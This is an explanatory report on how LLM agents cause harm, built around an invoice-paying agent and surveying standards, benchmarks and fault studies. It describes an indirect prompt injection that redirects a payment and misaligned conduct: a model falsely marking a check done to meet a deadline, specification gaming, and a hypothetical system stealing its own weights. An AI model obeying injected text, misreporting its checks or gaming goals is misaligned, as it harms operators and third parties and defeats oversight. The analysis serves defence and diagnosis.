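# Operational risks of LLM agents: attacks, misalignment and malicious use compared with design flaws

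## What an LLM agent is and four ways it can do harm

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large collections of writing to produce text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools so that it can take many steps toward a goal. It can search a mailbox, edit a file, run code or move money, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Businesses already use agents to write software, answer customers and automate office work.

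An LLM agent can do harm because someone attacks it, because its model acts on aims its developers did not intend, because its user wants to cause harm, or because someone specified or built it badly. The first three are operational risks, because the harm comes from an adversary or an unwanted disposition in the running system. A design flaw can cause harm without either, even when everyone uses the agent in good faith. It can go unnoticed and cause losses as large as those from a theft.

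There is no settled definition of an agent, as Singapore's official guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), notes. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute, gives a workable one: at least one generative AI model, plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also treats discretion as the defining feature, since an agent decides for itself how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. A program that always follows the same steps to copy the total from each invoice into a spreadsheet would therefore not be an agent, even if it used an LLM.

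### The model, the harness and the loop

An LLM agent consists of a language model and the prompts, tool definitions, memory, permissions, limits and approval steps around it, which engineers call the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The model does very little on its own. It samples a new answer on every call (*Phronix*, 2026) and keeps nothing afterwards except what the calling program feeds back in. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) divides the harness into six components: an interface for observations, a context manager, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance.

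Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for instructions and guardrails, and counts tools separately. The wider sense, which includes tools, is more useful for tracing failures because it covers everything a builder or operator can change without changing the model. The environment lies outside the harness, a distinction that United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also draws. For example, a bank is part of the environment, but the permission somebody chose to give the agent to draw on an account there is part of the harness.

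The agent works in a loop of reading, deciding and acting. The harness assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, the user's task, any stored notes and the list of available tools. The model reads the prompt and proposes a next step, often a request to call a tool with specific inputs. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the task ends or the agent needs input from a person.

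Two features of this arrangement affect almost every failure. The model receives the operator's rules and a stranger's email as one body of text, and it only proposes actions, which the harness executes. A limit coded into the harness therefore holds whatever the model outputs, while a limit in the prompt holds only if the model follows it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a database query, which the model may propose but separate software should decide whether to run.

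### Who is involved

The model developer trains the model, and the agent builder writes the harness. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and decides what it may access. The user gives it tasks. Third parties don't use the agent, but it reads what they write or its actions affect them.

One company may fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude and also offers Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on it. The builder's role can also be split, as in the current version of IMDA's framework, which separates platform providers from application developers. Each party has access to only some of the agent's parts, so it can fix only some problems. An operator usually cannot retrain the model, and the model developer has probably never seen the operator's payment rules.

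### Why an agent's failures cost more than a chatbot's

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang name three differences between agents and chatbots: agents have delegated authority, store state and encounter untrusted content. Each difference makes an error more harmful.

Delegated authority means that the agent acts with permissions that some person or organisation has lent it. If a chatbot gives a wrong account number, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent may already have transferred the money. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* that a standalone model affects the world only through its text, while an agent may control data, finance and outside services. Attackers can also exploit the agent's permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies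 from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, points out that an attacker who works through a trusted agent leaves audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

An agent keeps notes, partial plans and tool results between steps, and often between jobs, so an error can persist after the step that produced it. Su and colleagues warn that false facts in memory can influence later reasoning. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent whose model invents an inventory figure, and the agent then orders far too much or far too little stock in later steps.

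An agent's work exposes it to untrusted content in web pages, support tickets, emails and PDFs, any of which can carry text aimed at the agent rather than at a human reader. An agent with a mailbox reads whatever anyone sends. Combined with the other two features, this exposure means a stranger's email can alter a stored record that then directs money the stranger had no right to move. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, since it uses its user's authority for someone else's goal. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider it the most dangerous pattern.

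### An agent that pays invoices

A wholesaler might receive invoices by email from several hundred suppliers and use an agent to pay them. The agent has tools to read email, to read and update a register of suppliers' names and bank accounts, and to submit payments. It finds each invoice in the mailbox, looks the supplier up in the register, and pays. Its instructions include the rule "pay each invoice to the supplier's current account". They also include a check before the first payment to a new account. A member of staff must phone the supplier on the number already on file, and the agent must then mark the account as verified. The harness blocks payments to unmarked accounts.

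The wholesaler is the operator and its accounts clerks are the users. A software firm built the agent around a model that it rents from a developer. The suppliers are third parties.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how far it decides for itself how to act. The invoice agent has plenty of both. It can rewrite the register as well as pay from it, and nobody approves ordinary payments one by one. The wholesaler has an understandable reason for not requiring approval. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents while they run, describes a very similar finance assistant and notes that employees cannot guarantee to verify invoice details at scale. It is also easy to give an agent too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines a procurement agent whose operator, to reduce friction, gives it access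 to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment.

### Four routes to the wrong account

A design flaw is a gap in an agent's specification, construction or competence that can cause harm with no attacker, no harmful user and no unwanted aim in the model. Suppose an agent sends €40,000 to the wrong account because the payment rule is ambiguous. The rule specifies the supplier's "current account", but the supplier shares a name with a sister company, and the register lists a verified account for each under that name. The agent picks the account that a clerk added most recently, which belongs to the sister company. The gap may go unnoticed for a year, until the agent has to pay a supplier with two listed accounts. IMDA calls an agent's misreading of what its user wants "semantic misalignment". The term is confusing because misalignment usually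 means a different fault that needs a different fix.

An outsider can cause the same transfer by sending an invoice in a real supplier's name, with a line of tiny print stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has already made the phone call. The agent updates the register, marks the account as verified and pays. An adversarial attack is an attempt by a third party to make the agent act against its user or operator. It is called an indirect prompt injection when the attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, as in this example.

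Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case in *GreyZone*, using an open-source banking assistant. The invoice named Contoso Ltd as the vendor, and an automated attack tool wrote a note meant to redirect the payment to Alice. In one run the assistant selected Alice as the payee, specified a payment method, and then asked the user to confirm, as its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) required. The test ended there with no reply, no money moved, and the attack counted as a failure. A single run cannot show how often such notes work. Still, the payment to Alice reached the last step, where it was held back by an instruction that the model happened to follow. IMDA advises operators to enforce human approval in the system itself where they can, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt.

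In another case, the invoice is genuine and the rule is clear, but the supplier's bookkeeper has pasted another firm's account number into the template. The account is new to the register, so someone must phone to verify it. The clerks are busy, and the agent's task is to clear the day's invoices by five o'clock. The model marks the account as verified, although it has written in its working notes that nobody has called, and the money goes to the other firm.

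Misalignment is harmful behaviour that comes from what the model learned and that its developers would not endorse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, requires that the system knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to cover biases left by training as well as deception, so a misaligned agent need not have a hidden plan. The invoice agent's case differs from a misreading because its prompt contained both the rule and the fact that the phone call was missing. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a plainer example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. Meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose is called specification gaming.

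Malicious use is the use of an agent by its own user to cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a clerk who is stealing tells the agent that a supplier has moved banks, gives his own bank account as the new one, and says he has made the call to confirm the change. The agent does what an authorised user asked. The Australian guidance describes a similar case, in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent's broad permissions let the request through, so the operator's configuration contributes to the harm.

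### One loss, four repairs

The wholesaler's bank statement looks much the same in all four cases, but the fixes have little in common. The ambiguous rule needs to be rewritten and then tested on suppliers with two accounts. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering of this kind to work well where there is no adversary. The doctored invoice requires the operator and builder to stop text in an email from authorising a payment. The false verification requires the developer to change the model's training and, in the meantime, controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. The measures against the thieving clerk are older than LLMs, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list separation of duties, audit logs and approval workflows.

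If a repair addresses the wrong source, the same loss can happen again. A filter for hidden instructions will not catch the clerk's ordinary request, and a clearer payment rule does not help if the model marks checks as done when nobody has made them. Some repairs may also work against each other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that many techniques for aligning models plausibly raise the risk of misuse. For example, an invoice agent that faithfully does whatever its user asks will also do so for the thief.

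Not every published scheme separates attacks by outsiders from misuse by users. *The Shadow Self* (2026) sorts the failures of LLM agents into misuse, malfunction and misalignment, and counts malicious manipulation of an agent's inputs as misuse. This is reasonable for isolating failures that come from the model itself, but too coarse for someone who has to repair an agent. Outsiders and users call for different defenses, because the outsider who doctors an invoice has no login to revoke, while the clerk can give the agent harmful instructions without hiding them.

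The sources of harm can also combine, as Shah and colleagues stress about their own categories. At the wholesaler, the agent itself marks accounts as verified, which is a design flaw no matter who or what exploits it. If the harness accepted that mark only from a member of staff who had made the call, the doctored invoice and the corner-cutting model would both have failed. The sister company would still have received its €40,000, since both accounts already carried the mark, and the clerk would have set the mark himself.

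## Sorting a failure by its source

The four routes to the wrong account need different repairs, and Shah and colleagues sort AI risks on the same principle. They group two pathways to harm together if similar measures would address both. The grouping depends mostly on which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a bad human differ greatly from defences against a bad AI. It doesn't depend on the kind of damage, so two thefts of the same sum can fall into different groups.

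The principle gives four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The invoice agent illustrated misuse, by the thieving clerk, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm. A mistake is a harmful output from a system that did not know the output would lead to harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented the harm. They are less relevant when tracing a single agent's failure.

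None of the four groups clearly covers the outsider who hides instructions in an invoice, because misuse requires a user and the outsider is not one. The omission is understandable in a paper about harm on the scale of humanity, where the main human threat is a person who gains access to a dangerous capability. But anyone who runs an agent needs another group for outsiders, and the principle supports adding one because outsiders call for different defences.

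### What the model knew

The line between misalignment and a mistake depends on what the system "knows", an awkward word for an LLM. Shah and colleagues instead look at the reasons for the harm. They call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the model or its training. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it, even if the model cannot put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. In their example, the system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and has not said so.

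The payment to the sister company and the joke were both mistakes. The agent that made the payment had picked the most recently added account. A preference for recent entries is a property of the model, and a probe might well find it. But the preference did damage only because of who owned the account, and the agent had read nothing that identified the owner. The joke likewise combined a property of the model, its tendency towards dark humour, with a circumstance outside the model, the funeral.

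The test is less clear if the register does list each account's owner and the model overlooks the column. The cause is then presumably in the model, which suggests misalignment. But Shah and colleagues also say that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, and a lack of capability is in the model too. In practice, it is better to treat the error as a mistake if a more capable model or a clearer register would remove it. The agent that marked an account as verified had already written that nobody had called, so neither change would have helped.

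### Mistakes and design flaws

A mistake is an event, while a design flaw is a standing condition of the agent, and either can exist without the other. If the bank's system is slow to respond and the harness submits the same payment again, a design flaw causes the supplier to be paid twice, even though every output of the model was correct. A misread digit is a mistake whether or not the design is flawed. If it happens once in a hundred thousand invoices and the wholesaler has planned for refunds, the design may not need to change. But if it happens whenever a supplier sends a scan, the agent lacks a competence its job requires.

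Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they expect them to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. By "severe" they mean significant harm to humanity, and a payment of €40,000 falls far below that, so we can infer little from their decision about how much design flaws cost a business. They do name four remedies for mistakes. One changes the model itself, by making it more capable. The other three fall to builders and operators, who can keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, use "shields" that check each action before it takes effect, and deploy in stages.

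### The older division in car safety

Car engineers have divided a similar problem among three standards, all titled *Road vehicles*. ISO 26262 (2018) addresses hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. ISO 21448 (2022) addresses systems that work as intended but are still dangerous, because the specification has a gap or the technology cannot do what the situation requires. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk.

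ISO 21448 calls both problems functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may have no effect for years, until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, makes it cause hazardous behaviour. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. For the invoice agent, the triggering condition is a supplier with two accounts in the register.

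ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault. It keeps the two apart because engineers applying ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. The distinction is just as important for agents, because checking an agent against a specification can't reveal what the specification leaves out. For example, a tester who checks the invoice agent against the rule "pay each invoice to the supplier's current account" may approve the payment to the sister company, since that account was current too.

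A design flaw in an agent can fall into any of the three categories that the two safety standards distinguish. The duplicate payment is a malfunction if the builder's specification said to pay once, and the remedy is to correct the code. The ambiguous rule is an insufficient specification and needs to be rewritten. The trouble with scans is insufficient performance, which the builder can address by improving the model or keeping scans away from it.

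The car standards also make a useful distinction between kinds of user conduct. ISO 21448 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver who stops paying attention while a partly automated system is operating. It excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A working draft that ISO began to study in July 2026 keeps both exclusions. By this standard, a designer has to account for a tired clerk who confirms payments without reading them, but not for a clerk who lies about a phone call in order to steal. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse would leave out the tired clerk, who intends no harm.

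The division does not fully transfer to agents. It has no separate category for misalignment, because ISO assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448 along with all other insufficiencies. A model that had learned to skip checks would fall in the same category as a camera that cannot see in fog. Koopman and Widen also point out that ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons, so the wholesaler's loss would not count.

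### Four questions, in order

Taken together, the principle from Shah and colleagues and the line between foreseeable misuse and attack suggest four questions to ask about a failure.

1. Did a third party try to make the agent act against its user or operator? If so, the failure is an adversarial attack.
2. Did the user want the harmful result? If so, it is malicious use.
3. Did the model have what it needed to recognise that the action went against its developer's intent, and take it anyway? If so, it is misalignment.
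4. Which gap in the agent's specification, construction or competence let the harm through, and could that gap cause harm when everyone acts in good faith? If it could, it is a design flaw.

The questions about people come first because people leave evidence outside the model, such as the origin of an email, a login or the name on a bank account. The answers also affect the third question, because a model misled by a forged confirmation does not know what it would otherwise have known. The fourth question applies regardless of the other answers. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas can overlap and are not exhaustive. They imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own model weights, and they advise applying measures from both areas.

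For the payment to the sister company, the answer to each of the first three questions is no. Nobody meant any harm, and nothing in the prompt showed that the two accounts belonged to different firms. The only problem was the ambiguous rule, which falls under the fourth question.

For the doctored invoice, the answer to the first question is yes. The third answer is no, because the model had read that the finance department had already made the call. The fourth is yes, because the agent can mark accounts as verified by itself. An honest supplier who wrote "we have already spoken to your office" about some other matter might cause the same error.

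The bookkeeper who pasted the wrong number was a third party who supplied false information, but she was not trying to make the agent do anything, so the answer to the first question is no. This can be hard to establish, since an honest error and a fraud may look identical in the mailbox. The distinction still affects the remedy because a fraudster, unlike a bookkeeper, may study the agent's defences and try again with better wording. The answer to the third question is yes, because the model had the rule and its own note that nobody had called. The answer to the fourth is also yes, because of the same gap that the doctored invoice exploited.

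For the thieving clerk, the answer to the second question is yes. The answer to the third is no, because the model had no way to know that he was lying about the call. At the fourth, the wholesaler would find that one person can both request and confirm a change of account. An honest clerk who rang the wrong number could also cause a loss through that gap.

### When a bad reward makes a bad model

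The questions are harder to apply when a design error occurs during training. Shah and colleagues describe a system that learns to trade shares. Training rewards it for making money and penalizes it when somebody catches it trading on inside information. Training therefore rewards undetected fraud, and the system may come to "honestly believe" that its conduct is legitimate. Although a person made the error in the reward, Shah and colleagues class the result as misalignment, because they count incorrect training inputs among the intrinsic reasons and treat a flawed reward as a source of specification gaming.

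Suppose the developer of the invoice agent's model had rewarded it for finishing office tasks on time and never checked whether it had done the steps it reported. An engineer trained on ISO 21448 could fairly call this an insufficient specification. That label suggests correcting the reward, which will help the next model, but the existing one has already learned to report checks that nobody made and will keep doing so until the developer retrains it. Misalignment is therefore the better description of the running agent's problem. The developer should still record the faulty reward as the origin, because the word "misalignment" alone can hide the human error that caused it.

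A bad target in the prompt, such as the instruction to clear the day's invoices by five o'clock, is instead part of the harness, and the operator can delete it the same day. If the agent then stops inventing phone calls, the operator has fixed the problem for now, but the developer's model still lets a deadline override a safety check.

### When an attack needs a gap

Other cases are hard to sort because the failure requires two sources at once. An email that tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details is harmless if the agent cannot write to the supplier register. Treating such a loss as only an attack or only a permissions flaw can leave the other source unaddressed.

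Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer a finer vocabulary for these cases. They argue that the same action can be legitimate or a breach depending on who asked for it and why, and they require four properties of a secure action:

- task alignment, meaning that the agent pursues an allowed objective that its user has set
- action alignment, meaning that the individual action serves that objective
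- source authorisation, meaning that the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources
- data isolation, meaning that information flows only where permissions allow

In their scheme, an indirect prompt injection violates both source authorisation and action alignment. A jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get past the model's safety training, violates task alignment. They use "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do, for cases where an authenticated user reaches something through the agent that he could not reach directly. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which does have access, answers. The leak required both the employee's request and the agent's permission. The agent should have acted with the employee's rights instead of its own.

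The doctored invoice exposes a weakness in Siu and colleagues' formal definition of a secure action. They give an action the value *H* = 1 if it serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not. A secure action must have *H* = 1, and either every instruction behind it must come from an authenticated source *or* the action must have *H* = 1. The second condition adds nothing, because any action that meets the first also meets the second. The definition also conflicts with one of their own examples, in which a recipe website tells a cooking assistant to pay with a particular card. They call that a breach even though buying the ingredients serves the task, but their formula would allow it. The example is the better guide, because paying invoices is the wholesaler's agent's job, and checking only whether an action serves the task could let the fraud through. An invoice may supply an account number,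 but approval to use that account must come from another source.

The four properties identify which check an action fails, but not the source of the failure. In Siu and colleagues' example, a cooking assistant might add a frying pan to the basket because the recipe recommends one. They class this as task drift, since nobody told it to buy the pan. The cause could still be an unwanted disposition in the model or overly loose user instructions, and the fix depends on which it is.

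Car engineers encountered the same overlap. In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) noted that neither of two standards fully covered attacks on a car's sensors. The forerunner of ISO 21448 covered the limits of sensors but not security, and ISO/SAE 21434 covered security but not specific attacks. The researchers simulated a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a pedestrian at 25 km/h while an attacker jams its radar. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian too late to avoid a crash. With radar and a camera combined, it stopped in time under the same attack. The researchers also compared two settings for how many detections the system needs before it accepts that an object is there. The setting that required fewer detections led to fewer crashes overall, though the car sometimes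 braked too soon.

Dividing failures by standard can also leave a whole subject out of an analysis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety argument for a similar braking system, but it does not discuss security at all because ISO 21448 excludes attacks.

An attack that depends on a gap should therefore be recorded under both headings if the gap would be dangerous even without an attacker. Write access to the register is such a gap, since the agent could overwrite a correct account number through an ordinary misreading. The lack of a filter for hidden text is a missing defence, not a danger in itself, because hidden instructions appear only when somebody hides them.

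### Lists that draw the lines elsewhere

Many organisations will first meet these risks in a security checklist. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduced the best-known one in December 2025 for OWASP, an online community that publishes free security guidance. The checklist's ten entries are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

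Most of these headings describe the part of the system that fails or how a failure spreads. This helps a security team decide what to protect, but it is less useful to an investigator, because one heading can cover failures with different sources. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse covers ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs. The payment to the sister company and the doctored invoice could therefore both count as tool misuse, although they need different fixes. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes rogue agents as "drifting or being compromised", which combines misalignment with the effects of an attack. No entry is devoted to authorised users who intend harm.

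Placing an incident under an entry can also settle its cause too early. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use an incident at the coding platform Replit as their example of rogue agents, a heading they associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. An operator who accepts that description may not ask what the agent had permission to do. Microsoft notes in its own commentary that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, because its boundaries were unclear or its permissions too broad.

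Academic surveys tend to sort failures by where they originate. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier surveys for cataloguing visible risks without investigating their root causes, and divides threats into three kinds. Endogenous threats, such as bias in the model's values, poor reasoning and failures of execution, come from flaws inside the agent. Exogenous threats, such as jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection, come from outside adversaries. Interaction threats come from the agent's exchanges with tools, its surroundings and other agents.

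This arrangement helps researchers choose which component to study. But it groups a model that disregards a rule with one that cannot follow it, and a user who talks the model out of its safety training with a stranger who plants text in a document. Xu and colleagues also trace each threat to one of six underlying mechanisms. They attribute both injection and jailbreaking mainly to "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to keep instructions separate from data, which comes close to treating injection as a design flaw. A shared mechanism may well justify studying the two attacks together, but it does not give the operator one remedy for both.

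### An early test of three sources together

Researchers usually test for attacks, misuse and misalignment separately. *OS-Harm*, a benchmark from 2025, tested all three together in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its 150 tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model, in ordinary programs such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. The harms range from harassment and disinformation to copying out private data. An automated judge scored each run for accuracy and safety. Its agreement with human annotators reached F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect, so its verdict on any single run could be wrong.

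The tested models included o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. All the tested models tended to comply directly with many of the requests for misuse. They were also relatively vulnerable to injections, even though the attacks were static, meaning nobody revised the text after it failed. They only occasionally took unsafe actions of their own accord.

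These results date from 2025 and are not a guide to current agents. Even for that time, they cannot be used to rank the three sources by how much harm each does in use, because the benchmark's designers chose the tasks and how tempting or difficult to make them. The benchmark also had no separate category for design flaws. The ambiguous payment rule would be hard to fit into such a benchmark, since the flaw lies in one company's instructions and appears only when they are applied to that company's register.

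## Finding and repairing design flaws

Since public benchmarks will not reveal flaws like the ambiguous payment rule, the builder and the operator have to look for them themselves. They can borrow a procedure from safety engineering:

1. Write down the losses to avoid.
2. List every action the agent can take.
3. Ask when each action would be unsafe.
4. Find the missing rule, limit or piece of information that would let it happen.
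5. Repair the gap.
6. Test the agent with ordinary requests.

The first four steps are a short form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method for aviation and other high-risk fields. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, explains it. Engineers use STPA to identify which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, even if every part works as its maker intended, while many older methods are used to find parts that fail. STPA therefore suits the payment to the sister company, where no part failed.

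### One pass on the invoice agent

In STPA, a loss is any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. The wholesaler might list two: paying someone it does not owe (L1), and having an unpaid supplier stop delivering (L2). Suppliers would probably add the exposure of their bank details, which this pass of the analysis leaves out.

The analyst then describes the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst case:

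- H1: The bank has an order to pay an account that does not belong to the firm that sent the invoice (L1, L2).
- H2: The bank has two orders to pay the same invoice (L1).
- H3: An invoice falls due and the bank has no order to pay it (L2).

Thomas advises analysts to leave causes out when they define hazards. "The model misreads an invoice" is a cause, and an analyst who started with it would miss the sister company's case, which involved no misreading.

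The full method also includes a diagram of who controls what. Clerks instruct the agent, the agent commands the register and the bank through its tools, and the results come back as feedback. These commands are the actions to examine. An action can be unsafe because the agent omits it, takes it, takes it at the wrong time, or, in continuous work such as going through the mailbox, stops too soon or continues too long.

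| Action | Unsafe to omit when | Unsafe to take when | Unsafe timing | Unsafe duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a payment | A valid invoice is due | Two verified accounts appear under the supplier's name | Before the bank has answered an earlier order for the same invoice | Does not apply |
| Change an account number | The supplier has closed the old account | The new number comes only from an email | While a payment to the old account is pending | Does not apply |
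| Mark an account as verified | A clerk has made the call and an invoice is due | Nobody has phoned the supplier | Before the call ends | Does not apply |
| Go through the mailbox | New invoices have arrived | Another copy of the agent is already doing it | After the day's last bank run | It stops with invoices unread, or retries one invoice without end |

Each entry is written as a full sentence naming the circumstance and the hazard: "The invoice agent submits a payment when two verified accounts appear under the supplier's name (H1)." The circumstance is essential because paying invoices is the agent's job, and only some payments are hazardous. Analysts should record the entry even if a safeguard exists. The harness already blocks payments to unverified accounts, and an analyst who trusted that block might have crossed this entry out, but the block would not stop this payment because both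 accounts are verified.

To find the gap, the analyst asks what the agent would have to believe to take the unsafe action. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors reported a touchdown, so the computer treated the craft as landed and shut off the thrusters in mid-air. The invoice agent likewise takes the newest account to be the current one, and nothing in the register corrects it. The agent has neither the name of each account's owner nor a rule for suppliers with two accounts.

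To repair the flaw, the builder turns the unsafe action into a rule that the agent must not submit a payment unless exactly one verified account belongs to the legal entity on the invoice. The builder adds a company registration number to each entry in the register. The harness compares these numbers with the one on the invoice and passes the invoice to a clerk unless exactly one entry matches. Somebody has to look up several hundred registration numbers for this, and the clerks will get more questions.

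The tests should use ordinary invoices: one from a supplier with a single account, one from a supplier with two accounts, one from each of the sister companies, and one that arrives twice. Each test needs many runs because the model samples a new answer every time. Even if 100 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The tester should also count how many invoices the agent unnecessarily passes to a clerk.

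The *STPA Handbook* describes the four ways an action can be unsafe as provably complete, but this applies only to the table's column headings. An analyst who has never heard of the sister company will not write it into a cell, so the clerks should take part in the analysis. An LLM can also help fill in the table. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports good results from having LLMs work through a similar checklist, with practitioners reviewing the output. STPA gives no probabilities, so the wholesaler still has to decide which entries justify a repair.

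### From a requirement to an enforced rule

A requirement written in a prompt works only if the model follows it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an adapted form of STPA to derive rules that software can enforce. In its example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. When a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting to make room and, with no attacker involved, discloses the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

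Doshi and colleagues list what each person values, such as privacy or timely notice, and turn each value into a loss. From these they conclude that emails must omit private details and that everyone invited must hear about a change. They then restate these requirements as rules for tool calls. No email may contain data that is private to others, and one email to each attendee must directly follow each change. Software outside the agent applies such rules by blocking a step, requiring it, allowing it without asking, or asking the user. For the invoice agent, the harness could block the agent from marking accounts as verified, require a hold on payments after any change of account, allow payments with a single match, and ask a clerk about the rest.

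Doshi and colleagues checked their rules on a formal model, which is a logical description of the agent, using a program that searches the model's possible runs up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the modelled agent could still move meetings and notify people under the rules. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a running agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because if a clerk enters the wrong owner for an account, the harness will enforce that error every time.

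### Faults in published agent code

Builders can also start from faults that others have already found. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 open-source agent projects and analysed a random sample of 385 by hand. They identified 34 types of fault in four groups. Infrastructure and reliability accounted for 155 faults, including incompatible software versions and errors that the code silently ignored. Reasoning and control accounted for 86, context and memory for 67, and tools and integration for 62. The published counts total 370, so the breakdown omits 15 faults.

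The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was mismatched data formats, as when a model returns unstructured text to a program that expects a fixed structure. Next came dependency drift, at 21.9%, in which an outside library changes and the agent's code no longer works with it. In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered.

The sample over-represents faults that are easy to notice. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks, the shared code used to build agents, and only 37 from finished applications. Only 24 appeared as odd agent behaviour, which often happens without a crash. A payment to the sister company produces no error message, and the wholesaler would not post its payment rule on a public site. The counts are a good guide to testing an agent's code, but they don't measure how often a business gives its agent a bad rule.

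Faulty stopping logic is worth checking for separately because an agent that never stops can keep running up charges. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for loops in which each result can trigger another model or tool call with no effective limit. It flagged 74 loops in 6,549 repositories, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Seventeen were retries after an error, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents. Sixty-five of the 68 could run up model fees without limit.

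Fewer than 1% of the repositories had a confirmed loop. The true share is probably higher, since the program cannot detect an agent that keeps working but makes no progress. One confirmed case was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for "a real output" to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on attempts.

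Most agent frameworks offer a step limit, but a builder can attach it to the wrong loop. Suppose a helper agent may take ten turns, and a checker restarts it whenever the result is unsatisfactory. Each run stays within the limit, but the checker can keep restarting the helper forever. Hou and colleagues therefore check whether a limit covers the whole repeated path.

### When several agents share the work

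The wholesaler might divide the job between an agent that reads invoices, one that looks up accounts and one that pays. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of this kind and developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from 150 traces (step-by-step records of a run). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the full collection now holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

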